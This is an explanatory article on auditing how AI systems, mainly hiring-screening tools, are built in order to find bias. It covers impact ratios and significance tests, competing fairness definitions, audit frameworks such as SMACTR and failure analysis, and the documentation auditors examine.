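# Auditing how AI systems are built in order to find bias: monitoring, documentation and the choice of auditor

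## What it means to audit the making of an AI system

An AI audit systematically examines an AI system against a standard that the auditor chooses beforehand, such as a law, a company policy or the maker's own claims. In many audits, the auditor tests only the finished system, feeding it cases and comparing the results across groups of people. An auditor who examines the making of a system looks at the decisions people made while building it, such as what the system should predict, whose data it should learn from and which version to keep. In either kind of audit, the auditor may be looking for bias, which for now can mean any systematic disadvantage that the system creates for one group.

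The word "audit" came to AI from both accounting and social science. Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 required directors to give investors audited accounts, and workplace safety auditors later began checking what an organisation does against what it ought to do. In social science, an audit study is a field experiment. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that they had answered job advertisements with similar fictitious résumés under different names. White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than black-sounding ones. In AI, auditing includes both examining records, as an accountant does, and observing behaviour, as an experimenter does.

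In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) defines an audit as "a rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the claims, expectations or standards that apply to a system, a definition he takes from the MIT Press book *Auditing AI* (Marquand House Collective, 2026). On its own, that would cover almost any careful test, including one that engineers run on their own product. Diakopoulos therefore also considers who does the work. When the product team checks its own system, he thinks "evaluation" or "assurance" is the better word, since a conflict of interest can compromise the results. An engineer and an auditor can run the same test on the same data, but only the auditor's test is an audit, because the auditor does not answer to the people whose work is being tested.

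In an internal audit, the auditors are employees of the organisation that builds or uses the system, and Diakopoulos ties the audit's value to how much power and independence their unit has. In a third-party audit, they come from an outside organisation, whoever pays for it. In a cooperative audit, they are outsiders to whom the developer willingly gives privileged access. Usage varies. Groves (2024), in *Code & conduct*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, calls an audit by outsiders "second-party" when the company itself commissions it.

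### Where bias can enter

A company building a tool to screen applicants for customer-service jobs has at least nine decisions to make, and bias can enter at each of them.

1. Purpose: if the company sets out to find applicants who resemble its present staff, it carries the make-up of that staff into the next intake.
2. Label: a model needs something measurable to predict, and a proxy label (a measurable stand-in for what the makers care about) such as managers' ratings brings in any favouritism among the managers.
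3. Data: if few older people applied in the past, the model has little to learn from about older people.
4. Annotation: the people who score recorded interviews by hand may give the same answer a lower mark when they hear an unfamiliar accent.
5. Features: an input such as "years of unbroken employment" means one thing for most applicants and another for those who left work to raise children.
6. Training: the usual procedure reduces the average error over everybody, so errors on a small group barely count.
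7. Model choice: engineers who compare candidate models on overall accuracy may keep one that does worse for a minority than an equally accurate rival.
8. Threshold: when one group's scores cluster just under the cut-off, a slight difference in scores becomes a large difference in who gets through.
9. Release: recruiters may treat as final a score that the makers meant as advice, or use the tool for a job that the makers never had in mind.

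Researchers have names for most of these mechanisms. In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019), Suresh and Guttag describe representation bias, which comes from how developers define and sample a population, measurement bias, which comes from the choice of features and labels, and evaluation bias, which comes from unsuitable test data or performance measures. Deployment bias arises when people use the finished system in ways that do not suit it. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms, lists much the same biases. Its typical example of deployment bias is a tool that began as an assistant but ends up making decisions alone.

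The types of bias do not match the stages one to one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists nine sources of bias and places measurement bias in several stages, because a bad proxy can be among the features as well as in the label. It also describes two sources that a team could easily treat as purely engineering matters. Aggregation bias comes from fitting one model to a mixed population. For example, the link between HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, and the complications of diabetes differs across ancestries, so a single model can be right on average but wrong for particular patients. Learning bias arises inside the model, for example when engineers compress it to make it cheaper to run and its accuracy on minorities drops. The engineers may not have thought of compression as a decision about fairness, so an auditor who reads only the documents with "fairness" in the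 title could miss it.

Some of these mechanisms also produce nearly the same patterns in the data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that an unrepresentative sample can produce spurious correlations, for example between gender and some job-related trait, that look very like the correlations left by past injustice. A better sample removes the spurious correlations but not the historical ones. Someone who has only the finished dataset may be unable to tell which kind it contains, while someone who also knows how the company gathered the data has a fair chance.

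### Process audits and outcome audits

In a process audit, auditors examine the decisions, records, code and controls involved in making a system. In an outcome audit, they examine what the finished system does, usually by comparing its results across groups.

The main advantage of an outcome audit is that it can find problems nobody foresaw. If the screening tool rejects too many older applicants because of an odd interaction between two features, an auditor will see it in the rejections, even if no document mentions age. Outsiders can sometimes run the audit without the maker's consent by sending the system test cases, as Bertrand and Mullainathan sent résumés to employers. Auditors can measure the size of a gap only from results.

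Results alone, however, seldom show which of the nine decisions caused a bias. They can also mislead when the auditor's measure has the same flaw as the system. Suppose managers underrate women, and a model predicts managers' ratings equally well for women and men. A test of accuracy by group will find no bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes this point about standard validation, which checks whether a model predicts the proxy but not whether the proxy measures what matters. Its example is a health algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their needs. A comparison of selection rates might still show a gap between women and men, but the company could cite the ratings to argue that the women were worse at the job. A process auditor can question the ratings when someone first proposes them as the label, before there is a model to test.

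Process auditors can find problems that don't appear in the tool's results. The records may show that the team never tested the tool on disabled applicants, that it dropped a less biased model that was just as accurate, or that the test data included too few people from a group for a passing result to be meaningful.

A well-documented system can still be biased. Records can show that the team discussed its proxy label, consulted a lawyer and signed the form, but none of those steps makes the managers' ratings less skewed. Documentation covers only the risks that people thought of, and it usually stops when people outside the team start using the product. Groves warns that a system which appears not to discriminate in laboratory tests may do so once people use it in a particular setting. A process audit can therefore support the claim that the makers took reasonable care, but showing that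 the system treats groups alike requires evidence from its results.

A process auditor can start while the project is still a proposal, but an outcome auditor needs at least a working version of the system. Diakopoulos notes that before release, outside auditors also need either an invitation or a law that requires their presence.

### Measuring a gap between groups

Most outcome audits of hiring tools start from the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom the system recommends or approves. Groves explains that "selection" here includes every step at which an applicant moves forward, even those well before any job offer. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, so a ratio of 1 means the two rates are equal.

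Suppose a tool selects 150 of 500 applicants in group A and 105 of 500 in group B. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the impact ratio for group B is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70. The tool fails the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. Adverse impact is a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group under a rule that looks neutral, whether or not anyone intended the difference.

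The ratio takes no account of how many people stand behind it, and small numbers jump about by luck. The two-proportion significance test deals with that. The auditor assumes for the sake of argument that both groups have the same underlying chance of selection, estimates it from everybody together, and works out how large a gap luck would typically produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

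Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the rate for everyone combined, which is 255 of 1,000, or 0.255. The gap is 0.09 and the square root is about 0.0276, so z is about 3.3. This means the gap is about 3.3 times the typical size of a chance difference. If the tool treated the groups alike, a gap this big in either direction would turn up roughly once in 900 tries. By convention, statisticians call a gap statistically significant once z passes 1.96, which corresponds to one try in 20.

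With a fifth of the applicants and the same rates, the ratio stays at 0.70 but z falls to about 1.5. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in seven, so the auditor cannot rule out chance. A larger number of applicants raises z, as the last row shows.

| Selected in group A | Selected in group B | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 of 500 | 105 of 500 | 0.70 | 3.3 |
| 30 of 100 | 21 of 100 | 0.70 | 1.5 |
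| 6,000 of 20,000 | 5,700 of 20,000 | 0.95 | 3.3 |

The tool in the last row passes the four-fifths rule comfortably, and its gap is as unlikely to be due to chance as the gap in the first row. Neither number determines whether a gap of one and a half percentage points matters. An auditor does best to report both numbers, along with the counts. A "not significant" result from 200 applicants is weak evidence of fairness, because a test that small would miss many real gaps.

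A biased system can also have tidy records because small disparities compound across steps. Suppose applicants go through a résumé screen, an online test and a scored interview, and group B passes each step at 0.9 times the rate of group A. Each step satisfies the four-fifths rule, so each team can file a satisfactory report. But over all three steps the ratio is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, which is below four-fifths.

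The 0.8 line, which comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures that US federal agencies issued in 1978, has lost much of its official backing. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines were unlawful, and the federal government's personnel office, OPM, then struck them from its regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against job discrimination, rescinded its guidelines on 8 December, according to an Associated Press story published by WGAU as *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement for companies* (2026). TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* adds that employers remain liable for adverse impact under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The National Law Review reported in the summer that the commission had said its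 rescission would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Auditors can still calculate the ratio, and New York City's law on hiring tools requires it, but they have less reason than before to treat 0.8 as a legal boundary.

### Choosing a definition of bias

Equal selection rates are only one statistical definition of an unbiased tool. The first invented tool selected 150 of the 500 applicants in group A and 105 of the 500 in group B. If 120 of those selected from group A and 84 of those from group B would do the job well, then 80% of the tool's selections in each group are good. If 200 of all the applicants in group A and 140 in group B would do the job well, the tool has also found 60% of the good applicants in each group. It is unbiased by either of those definitions, but it still fails on selection rates, with the same ratio of 0.70 as before.

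The company could select 150 people from group B as well, which would make the selection rates equal. To keep 80% of them good, it would have to find 120 of the 140 good applicants in group B, or 86%, against 60% in group A. To stay at 60%, it would have to accept that only 84 of the 150, or 56%, were good. No cleverer model gets round this, because for any group

selection rate × share of the selected who are good = share of the group who are good × share of the good who are selected.

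Both sides equal the share of the group who are good applicants and are selected. If two groups have different shares of good applicants, the other three quantities cannot all be equal across the groups unless the tool selects no good applicants.

According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, whether the difference between 200 and 140 is itself a bias depends on what we assume about the groups. Someone who assumes they have equal potential will see a real difference in skill as historical bias, caused by unequal schooling or opportunities. If they are instead assumed to be equally skilled, the measurement becomes suspect, and the applicants' data cannot be used to tell which assumption is right.

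An auditor therefore has to name the definition in use, preferably before seeing the results, because a company that can choose afterwards can usually find one that its tool satisfies. The two definitions that count good applicants are also hard to apply, because nobody observes how the rejected applicants would have done. For those hired, "good" means whatever the label measured, which may again be the managers' ratings.

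## Planning the audit and running it alongside development

Choosing a definition of bias before seeing any results is part of planning an audit. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) set out the framework for audit plans that later authors have mostly adapted or argued with. Eight of the nine researchers worked at Google. The group borrowed from industries with a long history of auditing, such as medical devices, where US manufacturers have to keep a file recording every stage of a product's design. The framework is for internal audits, in which a dedicated team of employees works through five stages before release: scoping, mapping, artefact collection, testing and reflection (SMACTR). Raji and colleagues call the work "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and think that AI developers need to be slowed down.

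| Stage | Who acts | Main documents | Decision it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Auditors, working from the product team's requirements and the company's stated principles | Ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment | Which harms to look into |
| Mapping | Auditors, by interviewing engineers and product staff | Maps of the system and the people involved; interview notes; first failure analysis | Which risks to test first |
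| Artefact collection | The product team supplies records and the auditors check them off | Checklist; descriptions of data and models | Whether the review can begin |
| Testing | Auditors | Test results; chart of risks by likelihood and severity | Which risks are serious |
| Reflection | Auditors and engineers together, then management | Repair plan; design history; summary report | Whether to release, repair or abandon the product |
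| Follow-up | Auditors and the product team | Record of repairs; date or event that starts the next audit | Whether the repairs suffice |

The original five stages from Raji and colleagues end with a repair plan for the auditors and management to review, but don't include follow-up. *Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) adds that the auditor must make sure the company carries out the repairs before the next round. The auditor also decides what starts that round, such as a date, a release in a new setting or a build-up of complaints.

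During scoping, the auditors read the product team's plans, look for similar products elsewhere, and work out who could be harmed. They hardly touch the system itself. Raji and colleagues follow two invented clients through the stages. One wants a photo booth camera that takes a picture when people smile, and the worst outcome seems to be an annoyed customer. The other wants a tool to screen for child abuse, where a false alarm can split up a family and a missed case can lead to a child's death.

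Mapping relies heavily on interviews, because decisions that each make sense to the team that made them can still combine into a bad system. The auditors also begin the failure analysis at this stage. In the photo booth project, they identify people the product would exclude, such as some autistic people and people from cultures with different customs about smiling.

For artefact collection, the auditors list the documents that the team should have produced by then. Two standard items are the datasheet, which describes a dataset, and the model card, which describes a model. Documents are often scattered across teams or missing, and the auditors may write the missing ones themselves or make the team write them. A reason written down a year after a decision is weaker evidence than one written down the same day, because the writer already knows how the decision turned out.

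In testing, the auditors design inputs to trigger the failures on their list. For the child abuse tool, they would try varied family profiles to see whether the model associates risk with race or poverty. They then compare the results with the company's principles. The photo booth company could retrain its model on more varied faces and leave the automatic trigger off unless customers agree to it. The child abuse project might stall or end at this stage. Both clients are fictional, so the paper illustrates the framework but offers no evidence of how well it works.

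Developers repeatedly revise data, models and interfaces, so later audit procedures repeat the stages rather than going through them once. In *AuditMAI* (2024), the auditor can begin another audit as soon as one ends, and software ideally collects most of the artefacts. In *Checklist for AI Auditing* (2023), written for an expert programme of the European Data Protection Board, Galdon Clavell describes auditing as a repeated exchange with the developers. The auditor may sketch how the model, the surrounding software and the human decision fit together, and the developers then correct and complete the sketch.

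Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) adapted the framework for medicine in *The medical algorithmic audit*. According to *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, their version serves the organisations that adopt a tool as well as its developers. Outsiders get much less from the framework without the company's help. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) examines the social network from part of its code, with no engineers to question. Its auditors had a list of places where they could trace the system no further, instead of the system map and records an internal team would have had.

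*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026), which compares assurance frameworks, rates SMACTR as relatively mature in auditing but finds that its evidence comes mainly from documents. This criticism is fair for the collection stage but less so for the testing stage, where the auditors run the system themselves.

### How the plan can settle the result

The choices auditors make when scoping an audit can decide its result before anyone runs a test. They first have to choose which claim to test. Suppose the company with the screening tool for customer-service jobs advertises that the tool "does not use age". An auditor can check that against the list of features in an afternoon, and it may be true even if the tool turns away most applicants over fifty. Testing whether older applicants get through at a similar rate to younger ones requires data, and the tool could fail that test. In the 2020 audit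 of pymetrics, a maker of hiring tests, the auditors likewise set out to answer specific questions about the company's system.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of AI résumé screening, argues for testing the even more basic claim that the tool gives stable results. It cites an audit of two commercial personality-prediction products, Humantic AI and Crystal, whose results changed substantially with details such as the résumé's file format. When a tool is that unstable, a gap between groups may not reflect systematic bias, and the absence of a gap is not good evidence that the tool is unbiased.

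The choice of groups can hide a gap completely. Suppose another tool judges 1,000 applicants as follows.

| Selected | Younger | Older | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50 of 250 | 75 of 250 | 125 of 500 |
| Women | 75 of 250 | 50 of 250 | 125 of 500 |
| All | 125 of 500 | 125 of 500 | 250 of 1,000 |

A tool that screens applicants can have an impact ratio of 1 between men and women, and between younger and older applicants, but still pass only 20% of older women compared with 30% of older men, a ratio of 0.67. Unless the audit plan includes combinations of groups, the auditor will report that the tool treats everyone alike.

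The definition of bias matters just as much, since the tool that failed on selection rates was equally good at finding good applicants in both groups. The same problem arose with COMPAS, which the American justice system uses to estimate whether a person will reoffend. Yuan and Wang (2024), in *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems*, note that COMPAS violates equalised odds, which requires a system to make each kind of error at the same rate in every group. Benbouzid and colleagues use COMPAS as a warning that a system can meet its specification and still fall short because someone chose the wrong measure of performance.

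Even with the definition fixed, the auditor still has to decide what counts as selection. Suppose the tool that selected 150 of 500 people in group A and 105 of 500 in group B sorts applicants into "strong", "possible" and "weak", and the people it selected were the strong applicants. Another 250 people in group A and 285 in group B are "possible". Counting only strong applicants gives a ratio of 0.70. Counting both bands gives selection rates of 80% and 78%, and a ratio of 0.975. If recruiters only read the strong applications, the higher ratio is close to meaningless, though it would make the tool look fair in a report.

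The plan also needs a threshold for an acceptable gap. Raji and colleagues expect engineers to ask how close to parity is close enough, but offer no standard. A ratio of 0.85 would pass a threshold of 0.8 but fail one of 0.9. Now that 0.8 has lost much of its official backing, the auditor should justify whichever threshold the plan uses.

Exclusions are harder to spot because no figure is reported for the group left out. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam and colleagues, 2024) sets out audit criteria for New York City's law on hiring tools, and much of the detail concerns exclusions. A company may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the sample, but it has to justify the exclusion and report the group's size and selection rate. This requirement is sensible because a small share can still be a lot of people. In a sample of 20,000, a group of 390 falls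 below 2%. If 82 of them (21%) are selected, compared with 30% of everyone else, z is about 3.8, and chance would very rarely produce a gap that large.

Lam and colleagues also require the company to disclose every setting that customers can change, whether each one affects who gets through, and which settings the test used. A test of the default settings may reveal little about a tool that most recruiters have adjusted.

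Auditors also tend to leave out everything around the model. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI apply to the model and only 3% to the full system. Lam and colleagues give the example of a hiring tool that shows its results in pages. Recruiters may be much more likely to contact the candidates on the first page, so someone who calculates impact ratios without knowing about the pages may pick a cut-off unrelated to whom recruiters contact.

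Few of these choices have a single right answer, so the practical safeguard is to write them down before the tests begin, along with the reasons for them and what was excluded. A workbook from the Alan Turing Institute (2023), a British research institute, includes a written fairness position statement. A dated plan lets readers see whether a company chose a lenient definition, though it will not stop the company from choosing one.

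### Failure analysis

Auditors cannot test everything, so they need a way to decide what to test first. One method is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which comes from safety engineering. Analysts go through a system step by step, list what could go wrong, rate how likely and how severe each failure would be, and test the worst combinations first. *FMEA-AI* (Li and Chignell, 2022) adapts the method to fairness by explicitly identifying groups of users when rating a failure.

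Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, offer scales that a hiring team can use directly. They rate a failure's impact as none, low, moderate, high or critical, and its likelihood as rare, possible, likely or systemic. A systemic failure is part of how the process works and will recur until someone changes the process. A matrix converts each pair of ratings into a level of risk. For a high-impact failure, the risk is medium if the failure is rare, medium-high if possible, high if likely and critical if systemic.

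Here is one row of such an analysis for the screening tool, turned on its side.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Step | Choice of features: "years of unbroken employment" |
| Possible failure | The model marks down people who took a break from work |
| Who bears it | Parents who stayed at home, mostly women; people who have been ill |
| Impact | High: they lose the chance of an interview |
| Likelihood | Systemic: the model applies the feature to every applicant |
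| Risk | Critical |
| Test | Copy 200 successful applications, add a three-year break, leave total experience unchanged, and count how many now fail |
| Pass mark, fixed in advance | No more than 4 of the 200 |
| Repair | Use total years of relevant work instead, retrain the model and repeat the test |

Suppose an engineer objects that the model gives the feature very little weight, so the failure is only "possible" and the risk is medium-high. The test can resolve the disagreement. If 46 of the 200 copies fail, the auditors keep the higher rating and the team must make the repair. If only 3 fail after retraining, the tool passes and the auditors lower the likelihood. They would still compare selection rates for women and men, since the new model could disadvantage women through a different feature.

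Analysts can get the likelihood rating wrong if they rate all applicants together. A speech-scoring feature that fails only for people who stammer will rarely fail across all applicants, but it may fail nearly every time for an applicant who stammers. Analysts can avoid this error by rating each group separately. The ratings are still partly guesswork, as academics in focus groups told Broccia and colleagues, and analysts need clear definitions and examples to keep them consistent.

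A worse problem is that nobody can rate a failure that isn't on the list. Broccia and colleagues applied their method to recruitment at a machinery company and a public university, with two analysts who first worked separately. At the company, the analysts listed 15 hazards between them, but only 7 appeared on both lists. Working alone, one analyst would have missed 2 and the other 6. At the university, they listed 14 hazards with 6 in common, so one would have missed 3 and the other 5.

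The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by making two catches, multiplying their sizes and dividing by the number of fish caught both times. The same calculation gives 9 × 13 / 7 for the company and 9 × 11 / 6 for the university, or about 17 hazards each, so each joint list probably missed two or three. The true number may well be larger, because two analysts tend to notice the same obvious hazards and overlook the same obscure ones.

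Most of the hazards had little to do with AI. They included job descriptions that favour a preferred candidate, interviews without set questions, and tired reviewers. In both organisations, nobody was explicitly responsible for checking that people followed the recruitment procedure. Staff confirmed that the hazards were relevant and thought most of the proposed remedies appropriate, though some would be hard to introduce. The study did not measure whether the remedies reduce bias.

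### Fixed criteria or a plan for each system

A company that plans its own audit can make it easy to pass. To address this, Lam and colleagues propose a "criterion audit", modelled on the auditing of company accounts. An independent outsider evaluates whether a system meets the requirements of a law or other standard, using criteria that anyone can read. For the New York law, they wrote 14 criteria. Eight concern the analysis of impact ratios, three concern whether someone in the company is accountable for the risk of bias, and three concern whether the company has assessed its risks.

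The auditor first learns about the system through a questionnaire or interviews. The company then submits evidence for each criterion, and the auditor forms a preliminary opinion. Next, the auditor verifies the evidence, for example by watching staff rerun a calculation whose result they had submitted. Finally, the auditor publishes a report with the result for each criterion and an overall opinion, and the system receives a certificate that shows the outcome.

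Lam and colleagues prefer audits in which the company runs the bias tests and the auditor judges their quality. They argue that auditors who do their own testing may not be able to assess it impartially. They also admit that direct testing by the auditor may protect better against rubber-stamping, a real danger when the company chooses which evidence to submit. They disclose that they all worked for a business that sells such audits.

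Benbouzid and colleagues, who come from Volkswagen and several German research institutions, start from the system instead. Their audit has three phases, planning, fieldwork and reporting, which they adapted from the auditing of information systems. In planning, the auditor maps the system onto a general life cycle that runs from the first specification through data and models to deployment, then picks the steps that matter and takes questions about them from the European Commission's assessment list for trustworthy AI. In the fieldwork, the auditor compares what the developers specified with what they built, and can devise new tests if the developers' tests look inadequate. Employees or outsiders can follow the procedure at any point in a system's life, whereas Benbouzid and colleagues consider SMACTR too closely tied to internal audits and to one phase.

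Fixed criteria make audits comparable and prevent a company from choosing lenient ones. But their usefulness depends on the law that sets them. Lam and colleagues complain that New York's rules specify how to disclose impact ratios but don't require anyone to reduce bias. An auditor with a tailored plan can investigate whatever looks suspicious, but the results are hard to compare with those of other audits. Fixed criteria would be more useful to an employer choosing between two finished tools, while a tailored plan would better suit a team that does not yet know what could go wrong.

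There is little evidence on how well such procedures work in practice. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 works on audits that look beyond the model, and nearly two-thirds of them propose an approach rather than applying an existing one. Benbouzid and colleagues tried their procedure on two real projects and had problems with the records in both.

Their first pilot concerned a nearly finished tool that recommends to engineers how to calibrate a safety-relevant component. Some of the data and models from its development were no longer accessible, but the auditors still found that the interface did not make clear how uncertain the recommendations were, so engineers might trust them too much. The auditors suggested logging which recommendation the engineers chose, and sometimes shuffling the order to see whether they always took the top one.

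The second pilot had the opposite problem. GARMI, a robot that helps elderly people with tasks such as rehabilitation exercises, was still a research project, and its team did not yet have enough records of data and models. The robot watches a patient's face and stops the exercise if it detects pain. An obvious question about bias is whether it recognises pain equally well in everyone, but the auditors postponed non-discrimination and fairness until a later round, when there would be more evidence. They did not raise fairness as a concern in the first pilot either. The pilots therefore provide a good deal of evidence about the practical side of auditing, but almost none about whether the procedure finds bias.

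Benbouzid and colleagues conclude that auditors should check whether a system is auditable before planning anything else. They also found that late audits raise the cost of compliance, because developers can no longer trace a failure to its cause. They lacked a register of past failures, like those used in aviation, which would have helped them judge the risks.

### Auditing a company against its own principles

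In SMACTR, the company supplies the principles against which its employees audit the product. If those principles are accuracy and privacy, the auditors can complete every stage without asking whether anyone should rank job applicants by their tone of voice. Benbouzid and colleagues doubt that such a procedure can establish whether a system is ethical. Their own pilots had the same difficulty because they relied heavily on the developers' specifications, which Benbouzid and colleagues describe as a source of blind spots. Galdon Clavell concedes that audits of any kind begin with an existing system, so they do not prompt anyone to ask whether it should exist. *Fairness Is Not Enough* points to an audit matrix by Sloane and colleagues that includes a question about whether the intended use is justified.

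Raji and colleagues reply that outside audits tend to come after release, when the system has already affected people, and that outsiders often see only its outputs. Employees can examine the training data and intermediate models while there is still time to change them. In the worked row, if an auditor finds the career-break fault before release, the team can fix it by removing a feature and doing some retraining, but a year later applicants will already have missed interviews that a fix cannot restore. The pilot with the missing data and models supports the point about timing.

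The reply is sound but doesn't address this complaint. Early access makes it cheaper to fix what the company already regards as a fault, but it doesn't lead the company to recognize other faults. Raji and colleagues allow for cancelling a project, as with the child abuse tool, but no real company had money at stake in that example. They acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit and will find it hard to stay objective.

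Some of the remedies need few resources. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and people from marginalised groups to take part in the ethical review during scoping, when an objection to the whole project can still stop it. The auditor can assess the system against legal requirements, which the company did not write, as well as the company's own principles. Benbouzid and colleagues also suggest that developers write down why they believe the system is good enough to use, so that the auditor can challenge their assumptions as well as check the results.

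## The records an auditor examines and the access needed to check them

Once developers have written down why they believe a system is good enough to use, the auditor has to find the evidence for that belief in the artefacts the team produced. It helps to read these roughly in the order the team produced them, because an auditor who starts with the final test report may consider only the questions the team thought of.

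Aerospace engineers try to trace every requirement to the part of the design that meets it, and every part back to a requirement, a practice they call traceability. Raji and colleagues point out that this is hard to achieve in AI. Developers often cannot say where a large dataset came from, and nobody can read a requirement off a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), so written records have to supply this information.

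### Purpose, data and labels

The first record is usually a product requirements document. It should state the decision the system will support, the people it will judge, the quantity it will predict and the uses its makers rule out. For the tool that screens applicants for customer-service jobs, an auditor would compare this document with the training code. If the stated goal is to find people who will do well in the job, but the code predicts managers' ratings after six months, the team has chosen a proxy label, perhaps without noticing. A purpose such as "use AI to make hiring more efficient" is too vague to check, because any tool would match it. The auditor should also ask for earlier versions. If the sales staff began selling the tool for other jobs and the team then widened the stated purpose, the latest version will make it look as though the team had planned for those jobs from the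 start.

The next record is the datasheet, named after the sheets that list an electronic component's characteristics and test results. A datasheet for the screening tool should explain who gathered the data, when, how and from whom, and what is missing. It should also give the number of people in each group and the share of each group with a favourable label. An auditor can use it to find representation bias before anyone trains a model. In the photo booth example from Raji and colleagues, the datasheet covers CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. About 58% of the faces are female and 42% male, which looks reasonably balanced, but 78% of the people are 45 or younger. A datasheet that gave only the gender figures would be accurate but would hide the shortage of older faces.

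An auditor cannot disprove a typical empty answer such as "We use diverse, high-quality data from a range of sources." Such answers are common when the document is also meant to sell the product. A coalition of US state and local governments asks AI vendors to complete a "FactSheet" of 23 open questions. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 vendors and officials. Officials wanted to use the answers to check risks, but vendors often treated the form as marketing or a low-risk obligation, and worried about lawsuits and competitors if they disclosed more. When reviewing the forms, the coalition mostly checked whether vendors had answered the questions, not whether the answers were accurate.

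The largest developers also disclose little about data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they make public about their main models. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the most opaque topics. Some of the fall may be due to new questions and new companies in the 2025 index. Scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney, so how much a company discloses is at least partly its own choice. EU law now requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) describes the official template, which sorts the data by type of source.

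If people labelled the data by hand, the auditor needs every version of the instructions they followed. The auditor also needs to know who the annotators were, how the company trained and paid them, and how it settled disagreements. Most importantly, the auditor needs each annotator's individual labels. If the raters of recorded interviews agree about most applicants but not about those with a particular accent, the labels for those applicants are unreliable, but the model will still learn from them. Overall agreement can still be high, so the auditor should calculate agreement separately for each group.

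Keeping only one final label per recording destroys this evidence. Suppose a fifth of the raters hear a phrase as polite and the rest hear it as curt. If the company assigns three raters at random to each recording and keeps the majority label, that label will be "polite" only when at least two of the three come from that fifth, which happens about 10% of the time. Majority voting therefore halves the influence of the people who may have understood the applicant best, and an auditor who sees only the final labels can't detect this.

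Many published datasets have this problem. *Web(er) of Hate*, a 2025 survey of datasets for detecting hate speech, found that more than half of the datasets it covered (78) did not report who the annotators were. At least 48 settled disagreements by simple majority, and 9 threw out the items on which annotators disagreed. Throwing items out is worse than taking a majority vote, because it removes the hardest cases from the training data and probably from the test data as well. A single label makes sense when the instructions define a right answer, but not when the aim is to capture a range of opinion.

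*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025. The papers often reported how researchers recruited annotators and how much material the annotators labelled, but often left out the annotators' training, language skills, pay, backgrounds and level of agreement. Reporting improved over the period. A language model extracted these details from the papers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.61 against a checked reference set, while pairs of human readers scored 0.59 with each other. The broad pattern is therefore more trustworthy than the entry for any single paper, and the limited agreement between careful readers suggests that the papers often reported these details unclearly.

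### Code, experiments and rejected models

Data cleaning determines who stays in the data, so the auditor needs the raw data, the cleaning scripts and a reason for each step. A step that deletes applications without an email address for a former employer might remove 2% of younger applicants and 11% of older ones, because older applicants' former employers have more often closed. Another step might merge records that share a surname and a date of birth. This usually works, but it will merge different people if the data include a community in which a few surnames are very common. Neither step uses age or ethnicity directly, so the auditor should rerun the scripts and count the people in each group before and after every step.

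If the team kept only a file with a name like "clean_final_2" and no script, this record is effectively empty. A tidy script can also mislead if it is not the one the team used. The auditor can check by running the script and comparing its output with the file used to train the model. Comparing the two files' digests makes this quick. A digest is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different digest.

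An experiment log should have an entry for every model the team trained, including the ones it abandoned. Each entry needs the date, the versions of the data and code, the settings, the results overall and by group, and the reason for keeping or dropping the model. Here are three entries from an invented log for the screening tool.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Impact ratio for older applicants | Decision |
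|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 81.2% | 0.84 | Rejected |
| 17 | 81.4% | 0.71 | Released |
| 19 | 79.9% | 0.90 | Rejected |

An auditor who saw only model 17 would find the ratio of 0.71 and might believe the company if it replied that an accurate tool could do no better. That reply is hard to defend given the log, which shows that model 14 was only 0.2 percentage points less accurate. On a test of 2,000 people, that is a difference of four people, which could easily be luck.

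Gaps in the log can make a biased tool look fair. A team might train 20 equally biased versions of a tool and test each on a fresh sample so small that the version has a 10% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is then 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the team logs only the passing version, an auditor sees one test and one pass. Signs of missing runs include run numbers that jump from 3 to 23 and a bill for far more computing than the logged experiments needed.

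### Model cards, test reports and approvals

A model card should give people who did not build the model its intended use, known limits, the data used to test it and the results for each group. The card can expose a likely deployment bias before it happens. For the smile detector in the photo booth, for example, Raji and colleagues warn that someone may take a smile as proof of happiness.

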